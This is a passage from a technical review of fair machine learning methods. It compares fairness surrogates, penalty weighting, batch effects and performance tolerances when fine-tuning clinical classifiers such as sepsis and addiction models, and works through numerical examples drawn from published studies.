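*Enhancing Fairness of Visual Attribute Predictors* (Hänel, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem for penalties that use a network's ordinary scores. The paper shows that moving every score towards 0.5 can make the penalty arbitrarily small without changing any decision. The cross-entropy term in its loss counteracts this, because it rises when a model becomes less confident about cases it gets right. Some reduction in confidence may even help if the original network was overconfident.

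The Drexel fairness loss has no cross-entropy term, and a limit on the counted TPR wouldn't stop the squeezing, since squeezing doesn't change the counted TPR. This doesn't seem to have happened in the sepsis model, because its counted EOD fell too and the weights on several important predictors grew. Measuring the counted gap during training and using it to choose the final model is an easy way to catch the problem.

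### The weight on the penalty

Most methods that use such a penalty minimise the cross-entropy plus λ times the penalty, where λ sets how much fairness counts. In the Drexel method, the tolerance controls this instead. A larger λ usually lowers accuracy, but it doesn't reliably make the classifier fairer.

*Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (Leteno, Perrot and colleagues, 2025) varies the weight of the penalty from 0.1 to 100. The penalty measures the statistical dependence between the internal representations of two networks, one that predicts the label and one that predicts the sensitive attribute. The two text datasets are Bios, where the task is predicting people's occupations from short biographies and the sensitive attribute is gender, and Moji, where the task is predicting the sentiment of tweets and the attribute is race. Both scores are out of 100 and averaged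 over five runs, and higher is better.

| Penalty weight | Bios: accuracy | Bios: fairness | Moji: accuracy | Moji: fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82.8 | 87.2 | 50.4 | 99.5 |
| 1 | 82.4 | 89.0 | 75.2 | 91.4 |
| 5 | 81.8 | 88.9 | 71.4 | 93.7 |
| 10 | 81.6 | 88.6 | 70.1 | 92.7 |
| 100 | 81.2 | 87.9 | 67.9 | 94.7 |

On Bios, a penalty weight of 1 gives higher accuracy and fairness than any larger weight. With no penalty, the scores were 82.3 and 85.1. On Moji, raising the weight from 1 to 100 lowers accuracy by more than 7 points and raises fairness by about 3, though fairness doesn't rise steadily along the way.

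The strange result in the first row for Moji arose because Leteno and colleagues reported the stage of training with the best combination of accuracy and fairness. The penalty was so weak that the trained network stayed unfair, so the best combination came from a nearly untrained one, which was close to guessing and therefore treated both groups alike. The most accurate version at that penalty weight scored 73.0 for accuracy and 68.5 for fairness.

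Hänel and colleagues come closer to the Drexel procedure, because they train an image network for accuracy first and then continue with an added penalty on differences in a measure of classification performance. They tried values of λ between 0.1 and 1,000. On UTKFace, with age group as the target, the starting network was clearly unfair between ethnic groups, and each tenfold increase in λ brought roughly the same gain in fairness and the same loss of accuracy. The network was already fairly even between men and women, and a larger λ made both accuracy and fairness worse in that comparison. On photographs of skin lesions, where the gap between the sexes was also small at the start, the effect of λ looked random.

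A heavy penalty helps mainly when there is a substantial gap to close. Hänel and colleagues recommend starting with a small λ and raising it until performance drops noticeably. Khatti and colleagues also found, on data about law students, that a stronger penalty sometimes left a larger gap, which they attribute to the harder optimisation problem. They prefer to minimise the prediction loss subject to a hard limit on the surrogate gap, which avoids searching for λ.

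### Small groups in small batches

Optimisers often compute the loss on one batch of data at a time. This works for cross-entropy because the expected loss on a random batch equals the loss on the whole dataset, but a squared gap between groups doesn't have this property.

Wang and Yang use batches of 1,000. In the sepsis data, such a batch holds about 134 White patients who died and only about 31 other patients who died. With a TPR near 0.7, the gap in a single batch has a standard error of about 0.09, which is larger than the gap of about 0.07 that training is meant to remove. This noise doesn't cancel out across batches, because the gap is squared. The average squared gap equals the true squared gap (about 0.005) plus the variance of the estimate (about 0.008), so more than half of what the optimiser is minimising would be noise. It could reduce that part by making the soft flags more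 alike, whether or not this helps either group. These figures treat the flags as yes/no. Soft flags vary less, so the real share of noise is somewhat smaller.

In the addiction data, a batch of 1,000 has only about 17 non-Caucasian non-completions. In the sepsis data, more than a third of batches of 32, a common size for neural networks, would contain no non-White deaths, so the TPR for that group would be undefined in those batches.

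Khatti and colleagues prove that drawing a fixed number of cases from each group for every batch gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the gap. This sampling also ensures that no batch is missing a group. But their proof doesn't cover the squared gap, whose gradient is twice the gap times the gap's gradient. If both factors are estimated from the same batch, their errors are correlated and the product is biased. Using a separate batch for each factor would fix this. For a logistic regression on about 7,500 training patients with 15 features each, it is simpler to compute the gradient on the full training set.

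### Covariance, and why satisfying it may not be enough

The best-known alternative to the sigmoid is *decision-boundary covariance*, the covariance between the sensitive attribute and the log-odds (or, more generally, the signed distance from the decision boundary). Zafar and colleagues proposed it in 2017 and also studied the reverse problem, with a limit on the loss of accuracy. Khatti and colleagues show that it equals the difference between the two groups' average log-odds, multiplied by the product of the groups' shares of the data (0.14 in the sepsis data). Using covariance therefore amounts to replacing the yes/no decision with a linear function of the log-odds.

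Researchers still use covariance because, in a linear model, a cap on it is a convex constraint and its square is a convex penalty, so the starting weights don't matter. *Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction* (2026) penalises the squared differences in average scores because the counted gap is too hard to handle. Covariance in its original form targets demographic parity. It becomes a surrogate for the TPR gap when it is computed only among actual positives, as in the convex penalty in the previous section.

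But a group's average log-odds is a poor guide to how many of its patients are above the threshold. In the example, suppose that B's flagged patient has log-odds of 1.5 instead of 0.4. Both groups now average 0.6, so the covariance is zero, yet the model still flags both patients in A and only one in B. The sigmoid still shows a gap, which is 0.27 at k = 5 and 0.49 at k = 20. If the model's intercept then drops by 0.5, each group has one flagged patient and one missed patient, so the true gap disappears while the covariance stays at zero.

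*Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) proved in general that changing the intercept has no effect on the covariance, and showed that a model can satisfy the relaxed constraint perfectly and still be very unfair. It also tested more elaborate relaxations, including one that has a guarantee and combines a convex upper bound on the gap with a concave lower bound. On the paper's toy data, however, the two constraints had no common solution unless the permitted gap was above about 1.13, and a real gap can't exceed 1.

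The problem gets worse with flexible models. Lohaus and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,000 people from the Adult data and found that, when the model was complex enough, tightening the covariance constraint had no effect on the true gap. Such a model can satisfy the constraint by moving a few people's scores far from the threshold, which changes the averages a lot but barely changes the decisions. Covariance constraints gave reasonable results with linear models on Adult and on a Dutch dataset, but did little on CelebA with either linear or complex models. Covariance has the best chance of working with a simple model such as a 15-weight logistic regression.

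### Replies and newer surrogates

Lohaus and colleagues kept the convex surrogate but did not rely on its value to measure the gap. Their method, SearchFair, minimises the prediction loss plus λ times a signed convex surrogate, measures the true gap, and adjusts λ by binary search. As λ grows, the true gap moves continuously from favouring one group to favouring the other, so it is zero for some λ. Ten steps brought the gap close to zero on all six datasets they tried, and only one other method, a non-convex one, did as well. On Adult, where they required the model to flag equal shares of men and women, the resulting classifier gave nearly everyone the same label.

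*Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why this can work. Minimising a surrogate loss at a given λ produces the same decisions as minimising the true combination of errors and group gap at that λ if the surrogates' slopes at the threshold meet certain conditions. Logistic regression with covariance meets them for demographic parity. A person's best score is their true risk minus λ times the difference between their probability of belonging to the over-flagged group and that group's share of the population.

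This doesn't contradict *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*. The theorem concerns a fixed λ and doesn't imply that a covariance of zero means a gap of zero. It also has limits of its own:

- It assumes unlimited data and a model that can take any shape, which a linear model can't.
- It covers demographic parity and equal TPRs, but not equal FPRs, so it doesn't apply to the full Drexel penalty.
- It holds only up to a maximum λ. If the formula would give anyone a score below 0 or above 1, the loss has no minimum. One patient with a true risk of 5% who is 50 points more likely than average to belong to the over-flagged group would rule out any λ above 0.1. A squared penalty avoids this because it can't go below zero.

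The other response is to use a surrogate that stays closer to the yes/no decision. In *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) attribute much of the problem to people whose scores are far from the threshold, because they can dominate any surrogate without an upper limit. The paper recommends a sigmoid with adjustable steepness, which Wang and Yang also use.

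Khatti and colleagues build on that work and state that if every soft flag is within γ of 0 or 1, and the surrogate gap is at most ε, then the true gap is at most ε + γ. This guarantee is slightly too optimistic. If everyone in A has a soft flag of 0.9 and everyone in B has 0.1, the surrogate gap is 0.8 and the true gap is 1, which exceeds the stated limit of 0.9. The correct limit is (ε + γ)/(1 − γ), which is almost the same when ε and γ are small. For the four patients in the first example, the correct limit is 0.82 at k = 5 and 0.52 at k = 20. In a dataset of thousands, someone will always be close to the threshold, so γ will be near 0.5 and the guarantee will be of little use. A steep sigmoid can still approximate the true gap accurately if few people are that close to the threshold.

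Experiments by Khatti and colleagues support steep surrogates. They required one group's flagging rate to be at least a given fraction of the other's, on Adult and on the law-student data. The trained models fell well short of the required fraction with an ordinary sigmoid (k = 1) but matched it closely at k = 50. Training was no harder at k = 50, but they used the whole dataset at each step and a more sophisticated optimiser than Adam, so the result may not hold in the Drexel set-up.

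A third option is to choose a fairness measure that is easier to optimise. Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech*, warn that training on a surrogate risks "metric divergence" from the measure of interest, and design a differentiable loss for equal accuracy across groups. Their loss doesn't suit someone who needs equalised odds, because two groups can have the same accuracy with very different mixes of missed cases and false alarms.

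### From training data to new patients

Even a perfect surrogate would close the gap only on the training data. The gap can reopen on new cases, as it did with the large image network in the previous section. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) found the same tendency in a range of fairness methods on the COMPAS data, especially when there was little training data.

*Boosting Fair Classifier Generalization through Adaptive Priority Reweighing* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for much simpler models on Adult, with gender as the attribute. The paper's own method trains repeatedly, giving more weight to disadvantaged groups and to people near the threshold. FairBatch and label bias correction also adjust how much each group counts, but treat everyone within a group alike. Gaps are in percentage points. The first two columns are for models trained to equalise TPRs. The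 last two are for models trained for equalised odds, where the gap is the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps.

| Method | TPR gap, training | TPR gap, test | Larger gap, training | Larger gap, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 9.3 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 9.1 |
| Covariance | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| FairBatch | 0.4 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| Label bias correction | 0.01 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

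Most of the improvement carries over to new data, but a gap of almost zero in training can grow to one or two points. Equalised odds seems to carry over better. Hu and colleagues suggest that this may be because most methods didn't achieve it very well in training either, so there was less improvement to lose. Their own method did achieve it in training and kept it on new data, but lost 3 points of accuracy (81.5% against 84.5%).

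The Drexel datasets have far fewer people than Adult, so the clinical models should do worse. With five-way splits, the sepsis model trains on about 234 non-White patients who died. Even if training closed the TPR gap exactly for these patients, chance differences between them and the wider population would typically leave a true gap of about 3 points.

The test sets are smaller still. A model with no gap in the wider population would, on average, show an EOD of about 0.04 by chance on a fifth of the sepsis data, and about the same on a fifth of the addiction data. After correcting for race, Wang and Yang report test EODs of 0.0215 and 0.0226. Values that low are quite possible by chance, and on test sets this small they can't distinguish a model with no gap from one with a true gap of several points.

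## Keeping performance close to the starting model during training

The disparity penalty by itself would accept any model with equal error rates, however bad, so the Drexel loss has a second term, Ω (omega), which limits how far overall performance can move. In the sepsis paper, Chang and colleagues define it as

Ω = TPR − ε < TPR < TPR + ε

and add it to the squared gaps. As printed, the condition is true of every model, because the same symbol stands for both the old TPR and the new one. Their description makes the meaning clear: the outer two are the overall TPR of the performance-optimised model, and the middle one is that of the fair model. Wang and Yang separate the two. With M for the current model and M_ref for the reference model, their version is

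Ω = 𝕀{φ(M_ref) − ε ≤ φ(M) ≤ φ(M_ref) + ε}

where φ can be any performance measure and 𝕀 is an indicator. Neither paper gives a value for ε.

### The term as printed

An indicator normally equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 when it fails, so this term would add 1 to the loss inside the band and nothing outside it. Minimising the loss would therefore tend to push the model out of the band. The added 1 is large compared with the squared gaps of the original sepsis model, which sum to only about 0.009. In Wang and Yang's version, the disparity penalty cannot exceed 1, so the most unequal model outside the band would have a loss no higher than that of the fairest model inside it.

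A gradient-based optimiser wouldn't respond to this reward, though, because the indicator's slope is zero everywhere except at the edges of the band, where the indicator jumps. Soft flags don't help, because the indicator would be flat even if the TPR were smooth. Ω would therefore have no effect on training, and only the copied weights and the number of steps would protect performance.

Optimisation theory uses another convention, in which the indicator is 0 where the condition holds and infinite where it fails. Minimising the disparity plus Ω then means minimising the disparity subject to a hard limit. This is almost certainly the intended meaning, since Wang and Yang describe Ω as preventing degradation. But an infinite penalty has no useful slope either, so the formula defines the problem without providing a way to solve it.

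The published results don't show how the researchers enforced the limit. A short fine-tuning run that starts from accurate weights might preserve most of the model's performance even without a limit. Wang and colleagues, who introduced TLFO, say its split into two phases gives "fine-grained control over fairness constraints" and minimises the trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

The crudest way to enforce a hard limit is to measure performance after every step and undo any step that leaves the band. The fair model starts in the middle of the band, so the first steps are safe. Later, training can get stuck at the edge, because the step that reduces the gap fastest may leave the band even when a step along the edge would still reduce it. Measuring performance is still useful for choosing the final model. Wang and Yang's algorithm measures the EOD after each step and keeps the model with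 the lowest EOD under the target. The published version doesn't check performance when it selects a model, but that check would be easy to add.

### A hinge penalty

A hinge penalty is zero while the model respects the limit and grows with the size of the violation:

violation = max(0, TPR_ref − ε − TPR)

Wang and Yang's original sepsis model has an overall TPR of 0.715. With a tolerance of 0.02, the floor is 0.695. If fine-tuning lowers the TPR to 0.68, the violation is 0.695 − 0.68 = 0.015. The developers multiply this violation by a weight μ and add the result to the disparity loss. When the TPR is below the floor, the penalty's slope pushes it back up.

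The penalty weight μ has to be large enough that letting TPR fall below the floor doesn't lower the total loss. If giving up one more point of TPR near the floor would lower the disparity loss by 0.0026, or 0.26 per unit of TPR, then μ has to be above 0.26. Squaring the violation makes the loss smoother, but the penalty's slope is then zero at the floor, so training always settles slightly below it. In this example, TPR would end up 0.013 below the floor with μ = 10 and 0.0013 below with μ = 100.

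Both the TPR in this formula and the reference have to be soft. In the four-patient example in the previous section, the model flags three of the four actual positives, a TPR of 0.75, but at k = 5 the soft flags average 0.70. Measured against 0.75, an unchanged model would seem to have lost 5 percentage points.

Comparing soft values with soft values also helps prevent training from reducing the surrogate gap merely by shrinking the log-odds. Halving all four log-odds reduced the gap without changing any decisions, but it also lowers the average soft flag from 0.70 to 0.65, so a tolerance of 0.02 on the soft TPR would block it.

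### A multiplier that adjusts during training

The developers can avoid guessing μ by letting the weight adjust itself. They minimise the Lagrangian

disparity loss + λ × (TPR_ref − ε − TPR)

where the multiplier λ starts at zero. After each update of the model's weights, they raise λ in proportion to the violation. When the TPR is above the floor, they lower λ, though never below zero. Here is an invented run in which λ changes by 10 times the shortfall:

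| Update | TPR | Shortfall from 0.695 | λ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.680 | 0.015 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.685 | 0.010 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.692 | 0.003 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.697 | −0.002 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.695 | 0.000 | 0.26 |

The multiplier settles at 0.26, the rate that μ had to exceed, so nobody needs to know that rate beforehand. The final λ gives the rate at which disparity loss would fall if the tolerance were slightly larger. If λ ends at zero, the limit isn't constraining the model.

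A two-sided band needs one multiplier for the floor and another for the ceiling, but the two can be merged into a single multiplier that may be negative. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) shows this for the reverse problem of optimising performance while keeping a fairness measure within a band. When there are finitely many kinds of people, the problem becomes a linear programme, and the developer can find the right λ by trying a range of values.

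This guarantee depends on letting the classifier flag a person with a probability between 0 and 1. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018), which minimises error subject to limits on the gaps, also uses randomness, drawing one classifier from a set for each prediction. Randomising makes it possible to meet a limit exactly. For example, scoring four patients in seven, chosen at random, with a model whose TPR is 0.68, and the rest with the original, gives an expected TPR of 0.695. But a hospital might find it hard to justify choosing at random which model scores a patient.

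The Drexel method uses a single model and non-convex squared gaps, so it has no such guarantee. The multiplier may oscillate instead of converging, which is another reason to check the counted rates before choosing the final model.

### Limiting gains as well as losses

The band in both papers also limits any increase to ε. This makes little sense for AUROC, since a higher value is better, but it is useful for TPR because a model can raise its TPR just by flagging more people.

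Accuracy needs an upper limit because a lower limit alone would allow a model that flags nobody. About 83.5% of the sepsis patients survived, so such a model has an accuracy of 0.835, well above the original model's 0.675, and an EOD of zero.

But a ceiling can also block the better way of closing a gap, which is to raise the lower group's TPR. The sepsis model's TPR gap is 7.1 points, and White patients account for 81% of the deaths. If White patients have the lower TPR, raising it to match the other group's would add 5.8 points to the overall TPR, which is outside a band of ±2 points. If non-White patients have the lower TPR, raising theirs would add only 1.3 points, which is within the band.

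Losses are uneven in the same way. With a tolerance of 2 points, the TPR could fall by at most 2.5 points for White patients but by more than 10 for non-White patients, if nothing changed for the other group. The disparity penalty discourages such a fall among non-White patients if it widens the gap, but encourages it if they start with the higher TPR. Developers could prevent this by setting a floor for each group's TPR, although the smaller group's floor would be based on few deaths.

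### A fixed or moving reference

Wang and Yang write the reference model as M^(t−1) and explain that, for the limit on performance, this is the performance-optimised model. But in their algorithm t counts training steps, so the formula, taken literally, compares each model with the one from the previous step.

With that reference, small losses can add up. Ten steps that each lose 0.019 would take the TPR from 0.715 to 0.525 without breaking a limit of 0.02. The limit would also hardly ever take effect, because a single step at their learning rate of 0.001 rarely changes the TPR by that much. Measuring the loss against a fixed reference solves both problems.

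Accuracy losses can also add up across stages of training. If a developer corrects for race, then sex, then age, and allows each stage to lose up to 2 points of accuracy relative to the previous model, the final model can be up to 6 points less accurate than the starting model.

A fixed number is a poor reference when the optimiser works in batches. A batch of 1,000 sepsis patients contains about 165 deaths, so the TPR in one batch has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the floor is 2 points below the starting model's TPR, even an unchanged model would fall below it in more than a quarter of the batches. Comparing the current model with the starting model on the same batch is better, since an unchanged model then shows no difference. Using the whole training set at each step would also avoid the problem.

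### Choosing the measure to limit

A limit on the TPR does not constrain specificity. Moving the decision threshold can bring the TPR into the band whatever the feature weights are, so the limit is only a weak check on the quality of the weights. In the sepsis study, accuracy fell from 0.675 to 0.637. Only 16.5% of the patients died, so if the TPR did not change, specificity must have dropped by about 4.5 points, which means about 45 more false alarms for every 1,000 survivors. The race-fair addiction model of Lucas and colleagues also lost about 5 points of specificity, while its sensitivity rose slightly.

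The limit on TPR may not hold when the model is used. Chang and colleagues choose a threshold for each model separately. If they do this after training, the final TPR can differ from the one that training kept within the band.

Sensitivity and specificity can shift noticeably while the ranking of patients hardly changes. In Wang and Yang's addiction model for race and sex together, sensitivity fell from 0.809 to 0.765 and specificity rose from 0.798 to 0.820, but AUROC only fell from 0.864 to 0.861.

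The alternatives have gaps of their own:

- Accuracy mostly reflects the larger class. In the sepsis data, a loss of 2 points could hide a 12-point fall in TPR with no change in specificity.
- AUROC rules out models that score patients at random, but it lets TPR and FPR rise or fall together. To train on it, developers need a smooth version that compares patients who died with patients who survived. The sepsis training data contain about 7.7 million such pairs, so they would probably use a sample.
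- Cross-entropy needs no smooth substitute. Its units are the problem, because few clinicians could say what a 2% increase in cross-entropy means for patients.

For a hospital that will use one threshold, separate minimums for TPR and specificity at that threshold are probably the easiest limits to understand. Each minimum needs its own hinge penalty or multiplier.

### An earlier version with an exact solution

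Cross-entropy is the measure that Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Constraints*, limited when they applied the same idea to logistic regression. Their motive was legal. Under US anti-discrimination doctrine, an employer can justify some unequal impact by business necessity, but must cause as little of it as its performance requirements allow. They turn this into an optimisation problem:

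minimise |covariance| subject to L(θ) ≤ (1 + γ) L(θ*)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, L is the training loss, θ* is the set of weights with the lowest loss, and γ is the extra loss allowed, as a fraction. The covariance is the decision-boundary covariance from the previous section. The reference is fixed, and the limit applies only to losses.

For logistic regression, both the objective and the limit are convex, so a standard solver can find the exact solution without weight transfer, a surrogate for the limit or a well-chosen μ. The covariance still only approximates the gap in decisions. Developers who want equalised odds instead of equal flagging rates could compute the covariance separately among actual positives and actual negatives, which would keep the problem convex.

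For logistic regression, setting γ = 0 leaves no room to improve fairness, although Zafar and colleagues write that it ensures maximum fairness with no loss in accuracy. The limit then admits only models that reach the minimum loss. If two such models gave anyone in the training data different log-odds, the average of the two models would have an even lower loss, because cross-entropy is strictly convex in the log-odds. That is impossible, so each person in the training data gets the same log-odds from every admissible model, and the covariance can't change. If some features are redundant, the weights can differ, but the log-odds still can't. A neural network can have several distinct minima with the same loss, so γ = 0 might leave some room to improve its fairness.

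Raising γ slightly above zero lets the weights move much further. The loss is bowl-shaped near its minimum, so the distance they can move grows roughly with the square root of γ. In a linear model, the covariance changes in proportion to that distance, so if γ = 0.01 removes half of the covariance, γ = 0.04 will remove nearly all of it. The training loss can also rise a little without changing accuracy.

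A limit on the TPR behaves differently, because training for accuracy doesn't maximise the TPR. Even with a tolerance of zero, the 15 sepsis weights could still move in 14 dimensions.

Zafar and colleagues also propose a limit for each person:

L_i(θ) ≤ (1 + γ_i) L_i(θ*)

Setting γ_i = 0 prevents the new model from giving person i's recorded outcome a lower probability than the old model did. The researchers wanted this because of what happened in the Bank data, where their method for maximising accuracy under a fairness limit had equalised the rates only by changing predictions for young and old customers from subscribing to not subscribing. A bank might not want to give up those customers.

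They tested both kinds of limit on Adult, with gender as the attribute, and on Bank, where they compared people aged 25 to 60 with everyone else. They averaged the results over five random splits. They measured fairness by dividing the lower group's rate of positive predictions by the higher group's, and raised γ until the two rates were equal in training. In the per-person version, everyone in the favoured group whom the original model had classified as positive had to stay positive.

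With the overall limit, the model moved some people in the favoured group out of the positive class and some people in the other group into it. With the per-person limits, it added people from both groups to the positive class and was less accurate at the same level of fairness. A possible explanation comes from experiments on synthetic data, where the overall fairness constraint only rotated the decision boundary, but the per-person limits also shifted it to keep everyone they protected in the positive class.

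In the sepsis setting, a similar rule would ensure that every patient who died and was flagged by the starting model is still flagged after fine-tuning. This guarantee would not extend to patients outside the training data.

### Limiting the number of changed predictions

A model can keep the same overall TPR while swapping many of the patients it flags for others. This matters if doctors have already tested the old model and would have to test the new one again. Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates*, therefore limit the share of decisions that differ between the two models. Their problem is to maximise accuracy subject to a minimum level of fairness and

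P(old decision ≠ new decision) ≤ p

(The printed objective minimises accuracy, presumably by mistake.) The new model has to repeat every old decision when p = 0, and the limit disappears when p = 1.

If at most 2% of decisions change, accuracy can change by at most 2 points. The true positive rate (TPR) can change by much more when the outcome is rare. In the sepsis data, it could move by 12 points if all the changed decisions were for patients who died. To keep the TPR within 2 points, p, the maximum share of decisions that change, would have to be about 0.0033, or 31 of the 9,349 patients.

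Closing the sepsis model's gaps takes more changes than that, but not many. Changing one decision shifts the rate of a smaller group more, so the repair with the fewest changes alters only decisions about non-White patients. It would change about 21 decisions to close the 7.1-point gap among the 292 who died, and about 81 to close the 6.4-point gap among the 1,260 who survived, which together is 1.1% of all patients. The fair model actually trained must have changed at least 3.8% of decisions, because its accuracy fell by 3.8 points. Some of the extra changes are unavoidable, since a model with 15 weights can't change the decisions for a hundred specific patients without affecting others.

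Di Gennaro and colleagues prove a similar result for the ratio of flagging rates. Until the rates are equal, a given number of changes raises the ratio most when the changes either all add flags in the group with the lower rate or all remove flags in the other group. Suppose each group has 100 people and the model flags 30 in one and 60 in the other, a ratio of 0.50. Ten added flags raise the ratio to 0.67, ten removed flags raise it to 0.60, and five of each raise it to 0.64. The proof does not account for accuracy, so the best choice in practice may be different.

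Their method, COMMOD, doesn't enforce p directly. It multiplies each person's old log-odds by a factor r, which a small linear model computes from the features. At r = 1 the score stays the same, and the decision flips only if r is negative. The training loss combines four terms:

- cross-entropy, to keep the new model accurate;
- a fairness term based on an adversary, a second model that tries to predict the sensitive attribute from the new scores;
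- a penalty on the squared distance of r from 1;
- a penalty that encourages the linear model to use a few distinct combinations of features, so that people can understand the changes.

The third term only roughly approximates the number of changed decisions. Any changed decision adds more than 1 to the term, whether the person was at the threshold or far from it, and large changes to r that don't change any decisions can add just as much. The developers also have to tune the weights on the terms to get the number of changes they want.

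Di Gennaro and colleagues tested COMMOD on a law student dataset and on COMPAS, with race as the sensitive attribute and logistic regression as the original model. They compared it with an adversarial in-processing method and two post-processing methods that don't need the sensitive attribute at prediction time. At similar levels of accuracy and fairness, COMMOD changed fewer predictions than any of them. The difference was small among the least fair models, which had all stayed close to the original.

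In one COMPAS example, the ratio of flagging rates rose from 0.60 to 0.78, accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.62, and 8% of predictions changed. These figures imply that about 6% of people went from a correct prediction to a wrong one and about 2% went the other way. Even when few predictions change, the changes can still be mostly new errors. Fairness in this example meant equal flagging rates, a measure that can reward a wrong prediction.

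Developers can also limit how much the weights change, as Baharlouei and Ahmadi do by penalizing the sum of the absolute changes. In logistic regression, this limits which decisions can change. If the absolute changes add up to at most 0.1 and every feature lies between −3 and 3, no patient's log-odds can move by more than 0.3, so only patients within 0.3 of the threshold can get a different decision. Baharlouei and Ahmadi extend the penalty to deep networks by applying it to groups of weights, but this bound no longer holds there because later layers can amplify a small change in an early one.

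## Choosing how much performance change to allow

Developers who fine-tune a model for fairness have to set the tolerance ε themselves, because the papers that introduce the method give no value for it. Chang and colleagues allow the overall TPR to change "in a small range". In the abstract of the paper that introduced TLFO, Wang and colleagues promise "minimal performance degradation" without giving a number. The published results give only weak clues about ε. If Wang and Yang limited the TPR, and the limit carried over to the test patients, ε was at least 0.044, because the addiction model for race and sex lost that much sensitivity. If they limited AUROC, ε was at least 0.016, based on their sepsis model for race.

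### How much disparity a tolerance can remove

Suppose that the limit applies to the training loss, which may rise by at most τ above its value in the performance-optimised model. That model is at the bottom of the bowl-shaped loss, where the slope is zero. A small change d in the weights therefore raises the loss only through its curvature:

loss increase ≈ ½ dᵀHd

Here H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The gap between groups is not at a minimum at these weights, so it changes in proportion to d:

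change in gap ≈ gᵀd

where g lists the slope of the gap with respect to each weight.

The most efficient change moves the weights in the direction −H⁻¹g, which favours weights that affect the gap a lot and the loss only a little. A step of size c in that direction reduces the gap by c·gᵀH⁻¹g and raises the loss by ½c²·gᵀH⁻¹g. Setting the second quantity equal to τ and solving for c gives the largest reduction that the allowance can buy:

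√(2τ · gᵀH⁻¹g)

In an invented model with two weights, raising either weight by 1 widens the gap by 0.1, but the curvature of the loss is 0.2 for the first weight and only 0.02 for the second. Then gᵀH⁻¹g is 0.1²/0.2 + 0.1²/0.02 = 0.55. To remove a gap of 0.07 with the smallest increase in loss, the optimiser lowers the first weight by 0.064 and the second by 0.64, which raises the loss by about 0.0045. Removing the same gap by changing only the first weight would raise the loss by 0.049, eleven times as much.

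Because of the square root, the cost grows with the square of the reduction:

| Share of the gap removed | Share of the cost of removing all of it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 25% | 6% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 75% | 56% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 100% | 100% |

Closing the last tenth of the gap loses as much accuracy as closing the first 44%, which is a good reason to try a small tolerance first. Equalised odds involves two gaps, but the same table applies if fine-tuning closes both by the same fraction.

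### Where the square-root rule fails

The rule applies only to a performance measure that the original training optimised, such as cross-entropy. It doesn't apply to the TPR at a threshold. The weights can move even when the tolerance on the TPR is zero, so that tolerance can't be converted into a likely reduction in disparity. The rule should hold roughly for AUROC if logistic regression describes the true risks well, because minimising cross-entropy then also comes close to maximising AUROC.

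The formula is also accurate only for small changes in the weights, because as they move further, the curvature changes and the gap no longer changes linearly. This matters most for large neural networks, whose loss is nearly flat in many directions. H⁻¹ is very large in those directions, so the formula predicts that removing the gap will barely reduce performance, but the weights may have to move so far to remove it that the prediction no longer applies.

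Finally, the performance-optimised model minimises the loss only on the training data. On new patients, its loss usually still has some slope, so the first steps of fine-tuning may reduce performance slightly more than the table indicates, or may even improve the predictions. The formula also applies to the smooth gap used in training, not the gap measured by counting.

### A share of an existing model's loss

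One way to set the figure is as a percentage of the loss of a model already in use, as Zafar and colleagues do with γ. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, use the same kind of limit. They start from a benchmark model, such as the credit score that a bank uses now, and define the *set of good models*, a Rashomon set measured from that benchmark, as every model in some class with

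loss ≤ ε, where ε = (1 + δ) × the benchmark's loss

Here ε is the total loss allowed and δ is the extra share, so δ corresponds to the tolerance in the Drexel papers.

The FaiRS algorithm finds the models in this set with the smallest and the largest disparity. It adapts the exponentiated gradient method and can return a random choice between at most two models. Unlike fine-tuning, FaiRS needs only the benchmark's average loss, so an outsider can use it without seeing the benchmark's weights. However, the model it finds may make very different predictions about individuals from the benchmark's.

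Coston and colleagues argue that decision makers often know how large a drop in performance they can tolerate even when they can't say how much disparity is acceptable. A lender, for example, can easily name an acceptable default rate among approved loans. This is a reasonable argument for limiting the drop in performance rather than the disparity, but they limit average loss, which a lender would first have to translate into defaults.

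Percentages of a loss can mislead, because even a useless model has a finite loss. Predicting the average death rate of 16.5% for every sepsis patient yields a cross-entropy of 0.448. If the trained model has a cross-entropy of 0.40, a 1% increase gives up 0.004 of the 0.048 improvement it gained from the features, or about 8%. With a tolerance of 12%, the useless model would count as good, and it has no disparity.

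The danger is greater for rare outcomes. If 2% of borrowers default, predicting 2% for everyone has a mean squared error of 0.0196. A weak model might reduce this error by 2%, and a tolerance of just over 2% would then allow the constant prediction. Measuring the tolerance as a share of the model's improvement over the constant prediction would avoid the problem.

Coston and colleagues tested FaiRS on 7,414 applications for personal loans from new customers of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. They wanted to predict default while limiting the difference in average predicted risk between applicants from disadvantaged regions and everyone else. Only 44.9% of the applications led to a loan, and nobody knows whether the other applicants would have defaulted (the *selective labels* problem). So they estimated every applicant's risk from the funded loans and trained on those estimates, either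 for the unfunded applicants alone or for everybody. This works only if the recorded features capture everything that affected both the funding decision and the risk of default.

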